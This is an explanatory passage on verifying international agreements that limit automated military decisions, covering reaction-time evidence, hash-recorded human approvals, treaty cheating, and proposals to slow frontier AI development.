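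The speed of a country's reactions gives some evidence of whether it is keeping an agreement to limit automated decisions. A ship that answers a radar signal within a tenth of a second, faster than any person can react, must have done so by machine. A slower response doesn't prove compliance, because a programmer can make an automatic system wait five seconds in peacetime and remove the delay when war begins.

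Limits on where machines go and what they visibly do are easier to check:

| Limit | What a rival can observe |
|---|---|
| Uncrewed boats keep a set distance from other ships | Each approach, on radar |
| Uncrewed craft carry a mark | The mark, but not whether every uncrewed craft has one |
| No armed uncrewed craft in a named area | Their presence, though not always their weapons |
| No more than three automatic counterattacks | The number of attacks, but only once fighting has begun |
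| A person approves each attack | Almost nothing beforehand |
| A person decides on nuclear launch | Nothing from outside |

In 2013, two physicists, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposed a way to check after an attack whether a human had approved it. The attacking force would store the sensor data and the identity of the person who approved the attack. A program would turn that record into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. The force would keep the record secret and give only the hash to an international body. If another state later complained, the force would have to show the record to inspectors, who could recompute the hash and see whether it matched.

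This would prove that nobody had changed the record since the attack, but not that it was true to begin with. It also wouldn't show whether the person who pressed the button had time to think, which was the dispute about Lavender. Still, a government that broke the rule often would have to forge a record each time and keep everyone involved quiet. Enemy engineers can also look for violations by studying the software of a drone that fails to explode.

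### Cheating and the less scrupulous side

Sceptics argue that honest governments will keep an agreement while others break it in secret. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons, for example, did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built up an enormous programme while it was a member.

The United States nevertheless gave up little by complying. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons three years earlier, largely because a country with nuclear weapons had little use for them. This matches the row of the delegation game in which holding back is best even when the rival delegates. A ban on automated nuclear launch is probably similar for a country with hidden submarines, so it can be worth keeping even when nobody can verify compliance.

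Agreements that take away a weapon's main advantage have done much worse. Rules from the 1930s required a submarine to make sure that a merchant ship's crew was safe before sinking the ship, which meant surfacing and giving up surprise. Hours after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the United States ordered its submarines to ignore the rule. An agreement to keep a person in the loop when defending against supersonic missiles would probably collapse as quickly, so negotiators would do better to exempt such defences from the start.

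When one side secretly breaks an agreement to require human approval for attacks, the other side's losses depend on how long it takes to catch up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army loses 30 extra vehicles a day because it still waits for approval and its enemy does not. If the army notices and switches to automatic attack within two days, it loses 60 extra vehicles. If it needs a month to write and test the software, it loses about 900. A government can therefore join such an agreement more safely if it has an automatic mode ready but unused.

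If a country keeps a mode that lets its weapons attack without human approval, its rival may see that as preparation for cheating. Governments already face this problem with civilian nuclear power, since a country with a large nuclear industry could build a bomb faster than one without. Inviting the rival to watch exercises in which people approve every attack might reduce the suspicion, though it would not prove what the force would do in a war.

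No authority can make rival armies slow down the way an exchange can with its traders, so an agreement lasts only while each government thinks keeping it is better than the contest that would follow if it collapsed. A modest rule that both sides want to keep may therefore do more good than an ambitious one that each expects the other to break.

### Slowing AI development

Some appeals concern the speed of AI development rather than the speed of automated decisions. In 2026 an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* and Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, companies coordinate their progress and governments cooperate. In a 22 November essay, Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, warned against a "handover" of society to AI, according to VOA. Yassamin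 Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

A pause would not affect weapons that can already fire by themselves, such as Phalanx and Patriot. Conversely, two countries could keep a promise about human approval while racing to build better AI. Bessent takes this position, telling CNBC that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories must keep their lead, AsiaOne reported. The same week, his government restricted China's pace but not America's by tightening limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in other countries.

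A limit on development would be easier to verify in one respect. Training a leading model takes many specialised chips, which few companies can make, and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Governments can spot the buildings by satellite and track the chips and the power. But a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions, and better methods can improve a model without more chips. Inspectors would therefore need access to the companies' records, which is one reason to place outside evaluators within the companies.

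A slowdown could still affect the case for delegation by giving armies more time to test the models they already have. Even with Hegseth's 30-day deadline for fielding new models, officers would have time to learn where a model fails if its replacement arrived after two years instead of a few months. But an army that feared a faster enemy could use those two years to let the existing model make more decisions.
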